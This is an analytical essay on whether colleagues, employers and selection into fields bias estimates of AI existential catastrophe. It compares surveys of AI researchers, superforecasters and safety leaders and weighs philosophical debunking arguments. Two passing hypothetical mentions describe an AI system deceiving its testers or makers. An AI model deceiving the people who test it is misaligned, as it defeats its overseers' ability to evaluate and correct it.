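# Do forecasters' social environments bias estimates of AI catastrophe upward or downward?

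## What the estimates say and who gives them

An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by artificial intelligence on a stated scale, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The worst kind is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Neither has happened, so nobody can compute a rate from past cases, and the estimates are judgements. Researchers, forecasters, company heads and campaigners give probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called their p(doom), ranging from a fraction of 1% to well over half.

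Until recently, mostly specialists discussed these estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the company gave a figure above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

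Other people who have thought hard about the question give numbers more than ten times lower. The two sides differ in what they know, but also in their colleagues, employers, funders and news sources, which make up a forecaster's social environment. Each side can suspect that the other's environment has biased its estimates. Testing either suspicion requires knowing who gave each number and what question they were answering.

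### The groups

The largest sample comes from people who publish AI research. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited people who had published at six leading AI venues to take its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

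That survey is three years old and dates from the first year after ChatGPT's launch. The group ran another in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result measures a policy preference rather than a probability estimate. In 2023, 35% of those who answered a related question for AI Impacts said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the questions differ too much for the two figures to establish a trend.

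The February 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a meeting for AI safety leaders, meaning people who run or steer organisations that work on preventing existential catastrophe. The organisers polled attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers cautioned that such a sample leans towards people who have already concluded that the risks deserve their attention.

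A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that Good Judgment Inc. maintains a pool of superforecasters and adds top performers from its open tournament. The paper also cites evidence that members of the pool stayed accurate over several years. Domain experts are invited to forecast because of their work in the field being forecast.

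For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited 88 superforecasters, 59 experts in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and tried, with little success, to persuade one another. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to figures that Grace and colleagues reproduce.

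The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats the comparison regularly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Its experts gave written reasons and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts questionnaire. For Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

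National security professionals are the newest group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 of them. The institute had support from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Respondents compared the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe with their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% put the chance at or above that threshold. This figure can't be compared directly with the others, because the 61% can include both someone with a threshold of 1% and someone with a threshold of 30%.

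| Group | Date | Sample | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no time limit | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Same survey, second wording | October 2023 | 661 | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome; no time limit | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
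| Same survey, third wording | October 2023 | 655 | First wording, "within the next 100 years" | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| AI safety leaders, Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2022 | 88 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 2022 | Part of the 59 domain experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
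| General existential-risk experts, 2022 tournament | 2022 | 15 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts on the panel | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI experts on the panel | Same event | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
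| National security professionals, Institute for Security and Technology | Survey project launched October 2025 | 111 | Whether the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe reaches the respondent's own threshold | 61% said at or above it |

### Measuring the distance

Percentage points are a poor measure of differences between small probabilities. For persuasion, the scale that matters is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the event. Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever a person starts. The tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 3%, which is odds of 0.031 and log-odds of −3.48. The superforecasters gave 0.38%, which is odds of 0.0038 and log-odds of −5.57. The gap is 2.1 units, which means that the experts' odds were about eight times as high. In percentage points, the gap is under 3, but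 an equal increase in log-odds from the safety leaders' 25% would be a rise of 48 points, to 73%.

The tournament offers the cleanest comparison because everyone answered the same question, but the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for AI experts, so the two overlap slightly. The experts on nuclear and biological risk had no special knowledge of AI, yet their median was 2%, much nearer to the AI experts' median than to the superforecasters'. Technical knowledge of AI therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the superforecasters differed from everyone else in the tournament.

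Estimates also vary widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Half of the safety leaders gave estimates between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Among the 1,321 published researchers who answered the first wording, the median was 5% but the mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high estimates. A journalist could correctly report either figure as the group's estimate.

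### How far the question moves the answer

The odds implied by the safety leaders' 25% are nearly ninety times those implied by the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two groups estimated different things. The summit's question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and disempowerment accounts for most of some respondents' estimates. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. If only a quarter of the outcomes the leaders had in mind would end in extinction, their 25% would correspond to about 6% for extinction alone, which is not far from the 4.75% that the tournament's general existential-risk experts gave to AI-caused extinction.

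The summit's question asks about extinction or disempowerment from any source and does not mention AI either. At least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. LEAP gives a rough idea of how much including other causes could raise the estimates. Assuming rapid AI progress, its experts' median estimates were 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause.

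LEAP's forecasts are about another event, a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This disaster and permanent disempowerment can each happen without the other, since the disaster may leave billions of survivors in full control of their future, and disempowerment need not kill anyone.

Estimates depend as much on assumptions about how capable AI becomes as on how the disaster is defined. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance of disaster by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. That difference is 1.7 in log-odds, which is most of the gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, with no scenario specified, the panel's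 experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The safety leaders expect fast progress, and their median date for a 50% chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs is 2033. Their odds of disaster are about 16 times the LEAP experts' odds in the slow scenario and three times those in the rapid one. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

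The institute at first reported that LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability. But the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement, a critic objected that no probability could be derived from such answers, and the institute changed its report to match the question.

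The order of the groups reverses for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster in Wave 9 put the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. So superforecasters accept that AI can do serious harm. If they still hold their low extinction estimates from 2022, they disagree with the experts about the step from a serious accident to mass death or extinction.

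Medians can differ between wordings even within one sample. AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions at random, and the median answer was 5% on the first and 10% on the second. The second asked about failing to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome in the first, so it cannot be more probable. But the doubled median exaggerates how much the answers differed. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% even though the share of respondents giving at least 10% was only slightly higher on the second wording (51%) than on the first (47%). Chance could explain a difference of that size.

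Other effects in the survey are too large to be due to chance. Half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given probability of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The group naming years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the group giving probabilities put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same.

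The most extreme case comes from a study of laypeople, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different formats. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were first shown example odds for rare events. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, but expect quantitative training to weaken it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. This could also be because people who find a risk alarming spend more time thinking about it.

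### An open question and a request for a number

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers but did not ask them for probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint server and kept 4,260 completed responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3%.

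O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and they present the 3% as a corrective to talk of extinction. But the 3% covers only a narrow category. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full table, in which 4% named alignment and control (the problem of making AI systems follow human values or instructions), 2% named advanced AI, and 1% named disempowerment. Because one reply could fall under several headings, the four categories together account for about 10% at most, which is still a small minority.

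The London survey's result is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still spend far more time worrying about fake videos, which already exist. AI Impacts found much the same ranking when it asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information drew substantial or extreme concern from 86% of respondents, and a catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals came well down the list. The two samples also had similar general outlooks. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks, and in the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The headlines differed because the London survey asked what came to mind first, while AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction.

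### The complaint against the AI Impacts survey

Several AI researchers think asking for such a number biases the result. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the survey's questions come from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some questions tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Dietterich declined to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the venues surveyed did not include the main AI ethics conferences.

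Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and that AI Impacts has had support from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources, counts AI among the leading threats to humanity, and its donors have backed campaigns about that threat. O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that treating researchers as having privileged access to the future, and reducing their views to a probability, hides how uncertain and varied those views are.

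Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents so that people without strong views would answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

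Grace also compares response rates, giving 15% for AI Impacts and 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey, but that counts everyone who started it. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4% of the people they invited.

This defence is fairly strong on who answered the survey. It cannot account for the roughly 15,000 invitees who never opened it, but it makes it hard to believe that a crowd of worried activists produced the 5%. The defence is much weaker on the wording of the question. People who can barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else, which counts against the suspicion that worried respondents drove the result. But the match also raises the suspicion that 5% is simply the number people choose when a question asks for a small but respectable chance, because college graduates also gave 5% when asked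 for a percentage. It may still be a considered view. Grace's FAQ recommends treating the answers as rough estimates, useful mainly as evidence against the belief that nobody working in AI is worried.

### The puzzle

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in the question, the date and the assumed speed of progress, and the rest corresponds to differences between social groups. People whose careers focus on preventing existential catastrophe give the highest estimates, superforecasters the lowest, and published AI researchers fall in between.

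One explanation is that safety leaders entered their field because they were already alarmed and now work among people who agree with them. Another is that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where little usually changes within a year, and they apply the same expectation to an event with no precedent. Either explanation would produce the estimates in the table. The two groups answered the same question and their odds differ eightfold, so at least one group must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the size of the gap. An estimate in the middle isn't necessarily safe either, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

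## What it means for a social environment to bias an estimate

Each side of the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts can accuse the other of bias. To assess the accusation we need a definition, because an estimate can be unusual, or even wrong, without being biased. Bias here means a systematic gap between a person's estimate and what that person's evidence supports. The gap is systematic if a setting tends to push the people in it in the same direction. On the log-odds scale:

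stated log-odds = log-odds that the evidence supports + bias + random error

Random error from rounding, carelessness or a misread question mostly cancels out when many people answer, but bias does not. If a shared workplace multiplies everybody's odds by four, asking a thousand people there instead of ten makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

The definition refers to the person's own evidence because two unbiased people can know different things. An engineer who has watched an unreleased AI system deceive its testers should give a different estimate from someone who has never heard of the incident. A difference between two people's estimates also isn't bias if it arises only because they count different outcomes as catastrophes.

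The evidence may not support a single estimate. Philosophers call the view that one body of evidence can allow several rational responses permissivism. As Vavova (2016) explains in *Irrelevant Influences*, a person who values simplicity in a theory and one who values explanatory power may reasonably accept different theories on the same evidence. With no past AI catastrophes to count, the range of reasonable estimates could be wide. An estimate within that range can still be biased, because wishful thinking or a bad memory can lead people to break their own standards of reasoning.

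### Three routes to the same 20%

Suppose a forecaster called Nora works at an AI safety organisation and publicly puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while people across all workplaces who know as much as she does typically say 5%. Her social environment could explain the difference in three ways.

One possibility is selection. Nora already believed the chance of AI catastrophe was 20% when she applied for the job, and she applied because of it. Her colleagues have not changed her mind, and her estimate may be reasonable. But the office average is misleading if anyone takes it for the view of informed people in general, because those who thought the chance was 2% went to work on something else.

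Beliefs can also change. Nora's estimate was 5% when she arrived and rose to 20% over two years of lunches and seminars. If it rose because of her colleagues' views or approval, that is peer influence. But it may also have risen because she read the technical literature and found it convincing, and an observer would find it hard to tell which happened.

The last is reporting. Nora still believes 5%, but she says 20% because a low number would make her seem half-hearted about the organisation's mission. She might instead understate her estimate, believing 40% but saying 20% so that journalists and officials will take her seriously.

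These stories predict different answers in other circumstances:

| What happened | Nora's estimate before joining | Public estimate now | Anonymous estimate now | Estimate some years after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Change of belief, from colleagues' approval | 5% | 20% | 20% | Drifts back towards 5% |
| Change of belief, from evidence | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
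| Reporting, overstated | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Reporting, understated | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

An old blog post or application form could show whether someone already held their view before joining a field, which would point to selection, and an anonymous survey could reveal misreporting. It is harder to tell whether social approval or evidence changed someone's estimate. Checking whether the estimate changes again after they leave the field helps a little, but people who leave also forget the field's arguments and face new social pressures at their next workplace.

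The routes will often combine. Suppose Nora joined at 10%, now believes 15% and says 20%. Selection, change of belief and reporting then each contribute five percentage points to the gap between her and the typical 5%. In log-odds the gap is 1.56, of which selection contributes 0.75, or nearly half, change of belief 0.46 and reporting 0.35. A study that looked only at how people change after they join would miss the contribution from selection.

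### Testing for bias before the outcome

A weather service that forecasts a 20% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about 200 of them. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them. We would also learn little about which forecasts were better by surviving until 2100, more than seventy years from now. The tournament's AI experts gave a median chance of 97% that AI would not cause extinction by then, and its superforecasters gave 99.62%. If AI doesn't cause extinction by 2100, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure should be multiplied by only 99.62/97, or about 1.03.

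This leaves four main indirect tests. One is to follow people who change settings. If estimates rise after people join a safety organisation and fall after they leave, while the estimates of people who stay put hold steady, then the setting is a plausible cause. Comparing Nora with her earlier self also removes the effect of her temperament, schooling and anything else about her that stays fixed. But people choose when to move. Someone whose worry is already growing is more likely to take a job in AI safety, and that person's estimate might have kept rising anyway. A fellowship that chose among equally good applicants by lottery would make a much better experiment.

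A second method is to compare groups that know the same things but have different social environments. The tournament came close to this by accident when it included both superforecasters and nuclear and biological experts, since neither group specialised in AI. But such a comparison shows only the difference between the two groups' biases, so it misses any bias they share. Equally informed groups are also hard to find, because the people who worry about a subject are the ones who read about it.

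Comparing private with public statements can reveal reporting bias, but it cannot detect selection or sincere changes of belief. Actions are a rougher guide to private belief, since a person who expects a catastrophe may still pay into a pension in case it never happens.

Finally, a researcher can check each group's record on related questions that already have answers, such as when AI would reach some milestone. This assumes that a bias on one question carries over to others, which it may not. A community that cares strongly about extinction but not about benchmark scores could forecast the scores very well and still be badly wrong about extinction. Still, if all four tests gave the same result, it would be hard to dismiss, because each test can fail for a different reason.

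### The debunking argument

Critics seldom run such tests before alleging bias. They say that people in AI safety expect catastrophe only because their friends do, or that sceptics are calm only because nobody around them is worried. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson call these criticisms etiological challenges. A belief's etiology is its causal history.

Philosophers have a stricter version, the debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychological study of how people respond to explanations of their beliefs, illustrates it with an imaginary virus that makes its hosts believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. The virus would produce this belief whether or not sunlight did any harm, so a person who learns of the infection should stop trusting the belief. Applied to Nora, the argument runs:

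1. Nora's social environment caused her to believe 20%.
2. That cause does not track the truth. It would have led her to 20% whether the danger was large or small.
3. So Nora should lose confidence in her 20%.

The inference also depends on an unstated rule that people should stop relying on a belief if they learn they would hold it whether or not it was true. Philosophers have disputed each part of this.

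### Did the environment cause the belief?

The best-known case comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 Cohen could do graduate work at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving from Montreal to Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers relied heavily on a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of words alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, had argued that the distinction was an illusion. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they failed. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he could not believe this was a coincidence.

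Cohen grants that students at both places had reasons for their conclusions and had reflected on them. Their conclusions differed because of where they studied, since each group found the reasons it heard from its own teachers and friends more persuasive. Likewise, a critic can grant that Nora has thought carefully about AI and still hold the first premise, that with the same reading and different colleagues she would have ended up at 5%.

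But influence is unusually easy to identify in Cohen's case. Cohen knew little about Oxford philosophy before arriving, so we can rule out that people chose Oxford because they already believed in the distinction. People who join AI safety organisations usually know what their future colleagues think, and many join for that reason. A correlation between workplace and estimate is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than it was in Cohen's case. If Nora already believed 20% when she applied, the first premise is false of her workplace. A critic could then blame an earlier environment, such as her university friends or the forums she read as a teenager, but that new claim would need its own evidence.

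There is little doubt that social surroundings can shape opinions on scientific questions. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that cultural background drives people's attitudes to politically contentious science, including global warming. This research makes social influence believable in general but doesn't establish it for any particular forecaster.

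### Does the cause track the truth?

A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because of a memory. The memory both explains and justifies the belief, so nobody would think the explanation discredits it.

A workplace can play the same role as the memory. Staff at AI companies see systems and test results that outsiders have not seen. If those results are alarming, Nora's colleagues are alarmed partly because the danger is real, and the second premise is false.

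This objection is serious but limited. Unreleased systems show what AI will be able to do in the near future, but they show much less about whether humanity would lose control of far more capable systems, which is where most of the disagreement lies. Many people with high estimates work at charities and universities that have no special access. If the objection is right, outsiders' estimates should move towards insiders' earlier ones once a company releases its systems and outsiders can examine them. If the gap lasts for years after the release, inside information probably didn't cause it.

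An influence that carries no evidence does not necessarily undermine a belief. Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected someone's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Nearly all our beliefs have been influenced this way, and if every such influence undermined a belief, we would have to give up almost all of them. To separate the harmful cases, Vavova imagines a psychology experiment. You watch a short video and read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and you leave convinced that they do. The experimenters later write to say that half the videos contained subliminal cues that made viewers misread the data, but they won't tell you which video you saw.

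You should now be less sure that pet therapy works. You can't argue that because it works and you believe it works, you must have been lucky with your video. The experimenters could also have been influenced by somebody's subliminal cues, but for them this is only a possibility, whereas you have evidence that puts your chance at about 50%. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

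The rule excludes some popular defences because they assume what is in dispute. Nora cannot defend her office's influence by saying that AI really is dangerous and her colleagues helped her see it, and a sceptic cannot say that AI is obviously manageable and sensible company prevented a panic. The rule does allow facts about the settings themselves, such as whether an organisation hires people who disagree with it. Vavova suggests that if Quine had been charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen would have had reason to suspect that Harvard students were following a guru, and so less reason to worry about Oxford's influence on him.

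Both sides in the AI dispute have some credentials that don't presuppose their conclusions. Superforecasters can point to their accuracy in tournaments, and AI experts to their technical knowledge. But the superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions, and knowing how a neural network learns is only part of knowing how a civilisation might fail. Nobody's grounds for a probability of human extinction are as strong as those in Cohen's example of people who grew up believing that the Earth is round. Those people need not worry that a flat-Earth upbringing would have taught them otherwise, because they can reasonably regard their grounds as overwhelming.

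### Should confidence fall?

Cohen's own version of the argument goes further than Vavova's and concludes that many inherited beliefs are irrational. The first premise is that it is not rational to believe something over a rival view when you know you lack good reason to. The second is that you lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those of the people who hold the rival view. The third is that in many cases people can see that they hold one view rather than the other because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds.

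Insiders on both sides of the debate over AI risk probably know a deeper case for their own view than outsiders hear, so having this knowledge doesn't rule out bias. People who work on AI safety often feel that critics know only a crude version of their arguments, and they may be right. Cohen felt the same way about attacks on Marxism, but did not think this helped to defend his own belief. A safety researcher who has read a hundred papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers may have read very little on why earlier predictions of disaster failed.

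Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, partly because its conclusion is so hard to accept. Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that it is fallacious and treats the difference between the cause of a belief and the reason for it as central to the dispute. Amia Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* describes much of twentieth-century intellectual history as a war over this issue, between thinkers who investigated the origins of ideas and others, such as Karl Popper, who thought those origins irrelevant to whether the ideas were true. Popper's side is right on that narrow point. Learning that Nora's friends talked her into 20% doesn't make her arguments for it any worse, and the chance of catastrophe might still be 20%. But it does affect how far other people can rely on her having weighed those arguments correctly.

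White doubts that a belief's social origin is a separate reason to worry about it. As Vavova reports his view, Cohen's discovery is disturbing only because it reveals that intelligent people disagree. If so, someone who already knows that superforecasters and AI experts disagree gets no further reason for doubt from learning about their social environments. Vavova answers with cases where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their unanimity would not be reassuring. I think Vavova's answer is stronger, and it matters here because superforecasters and experts could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

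Adam Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, focuses on how the environment influenced the belief. He compares Cohen's position with that of a pilot who calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the altitude is high enough to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement without the victim feeling it. The pilot should trust the calculation less, even if it happens to be flawless. Similarly, if Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning but students are less critical of their own professors' arguments, a student who learns this should become more cautious. But if the two universities teach different standards and the students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks a student may keep the belief and count it as good luck to have gone to the right place.

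Schechter replies in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that this is too lenient on the student. If people get a difficult subject right, there ought to be some explanation of how they did it. Someone who believes that a benevolent God gave them their standards of reasoning has such an explanation, but someone who believes that God picked the standards by tossing coins does not, and should be less confident that their standards are correct.

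AI forecasters may well differ in this deeper way. Suppose superforecasters start from how rarely anything drastic happens, while safety researchers start from arguments about how very capable systems would behave. Each group could apply its own standards correctly. Elga would let both keep relying on their standards, whereas Schechter would ask each group why its community should have ended up with the right ones. Schechter's question is the useful one for a reader who belongs to neither group, because Elga's permission applies only to people who already hold the standards.

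Losing confidence in an estimate is also different from lowering it. Vavova points out that the right revision can go up or down, depending on what the influence did. Showing only that Nora's environment influenced her therefore doesn't show which way she should revise. If she thinks it equally likely that her office raised her estimate from 5% to 20% and that it had no effect, she might take the average, 12.5%. But if her employer lobbies politicians and rewards staff who sound moderate, it may have lowered her estimate from 30%, and correcting for that would raise it.

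### The same argument against the sceptics

Cohen imagines identical twins who grew up apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would probably hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. They might then hold only to the Christianity they share, until they meet a third sister, who is Jewish. All three might then hold only to their belief in God, until they meet a fourth, who is an atheist. Upbringing explains the atheist's disbelief just as well as it explains her sisters' belief, and the meeting may shake her confidence too.

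Low estimates of AI risk have social origins, just as high ones do. Superforecasters bring habits from short-range tournaments, and a researcher in a department where everybody finds talk of extinction silly has a reason to find it silly too. If the debunking argument counts against Nora whenever her colleagues agree with her, it also counts against sceptics whenever their colleagues agree with them.

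Doubting every forecaster's estimate because of social influence gives no reason to prefer the lowest one. A person who loses faith in a religious doctrine can suspend judgement, but a government deciding whether to restrict a technology has to act on some view of the risk, and treating the chance of catastrophe as zero is itself an estimate. Preferring one estimate on the grounds of social influence requires evidence that one environment distorts judgement more than another, or in a particular direction.

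Often that evidence will be worrying enough to take seriously but won't justify abandoning an estimate. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases and argues that they give a person reason to investigate further while keeping the belief for now. Nora could start by finding out what her colleagues believed before they joined, and what happened to the applicants who thought the risk was small.

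## Who enters the field and which arguments get made

Most people who hear that AI might destroy humanity never apply to a safety organisation. Some who are alarmed do apply, while others think the danger is small and build AI systems, or lose interest and work on something else. This sorting can leave one workplace with mostly high estimates and another with mostly low ones before colleagues influence each other.

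### Sorting without persuasion

Suppose many people hear the same case for AI risk, and each makes an initial estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe. In log-odds, these estimates follow a normal distribution centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of people give estimates between 0.2% and 4%. Suppose also that only people with estimates above 10% go into AI safety.

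In log-odds, 1% is −4.60 and 10% is −2.20. The entry threshold is therefore 2.40 units above the centre, or 1.6 standard deviations, and about 5% of people are beyond it. Their average comes from the standard formula for the tail of a normal distribution:

average log-odds of those who join = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here μ is the centre, σ is the standard deviation, z is the threshold measured in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of people below it. The result is −4.60 + 1.5 × 2.02, or about −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%. The odds these people give are about 20 times those given by the typical person who heard the same case, even though nobody has changed their mind.

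We can also infer little about opinion outside the field from the average inside it. The next table keeps the 10% threshold and the standard deviation of 1.5 but changes the typical first impression.

| Typical first impression | Share of people who join | Average among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 14% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 31% | 23% |

The typical impression rises fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the joiners' average rises only from 14% to 23%. So a journalist who learns the average estimate in a safety organisation learns roughly how worried people have to be to work there, but very little about what most people think of the arguments. The share of people who join after hearing the arguments would be much more informative, but nobody counts those who hear them and don't join.

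Conversely, if people take jobs building AI only when their impression is below 0.1%, about 6% of the original population qualify, and their average is 0.05%. The odds in the two workplaces then differ about 400-fold, although everyone started with the same information. Under a more realistic rule, where anyone below 1% is willing to build AI, half the population qualifies and the average is 0.3%.

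Self-selection distorts small groups the most. When the alarmed 5% leave for safety work, the average estimate among everyone else falls only from 1% to 0.8%. A large field that is easy to enter, such as AI research, should therefore reflect informed opinion more accurately than a small field that people enter because of their views on AI catastrophe.

The estimates of real safety leaders look much like what such a filter would produce. In the poll before the February 2026 summit, the median was 25% and half the answers were between 14% and 50%. If we keep the centre at 1% and the threshold at 10% but widen the standard deviation to 2.5, the people who join have a median estimate of 24%, and half of them are between 15% and 43%. Because we picked the spread to match the data, the match is weak evidence that selection did produce these estimates, but it does show that selection could have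 produced them without peer influence or inside information.

None of this shows that 17% is too high. The arithmetic is the same whether first impressions differ because of random error or because some people understand the subject better. If impressions scatter randomly around the truth, the people who join are those whose errors ran upward, and they should lower their estimates. If the differences come from better understanding, those who join may have seen the danger sooner.

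### Signs of sorting in the real groups

In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat. Some of the experts may have gone because they were already worried about AI, and others may have become worried there, but we can't determine from the percentages how many did each.

The evidence that people who are less alarmed about AI are more likely to go into building it is weaker than one might expect. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%. If only people with low estimates worked for companies, the industry figure should be lower. It may not be lower partly because some people join AI companies out of alarm, hoping to make the technology safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has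 given an estimate of 25%, which would be ordinary at a safety charity. These samples all leave out people who left the field altogether.

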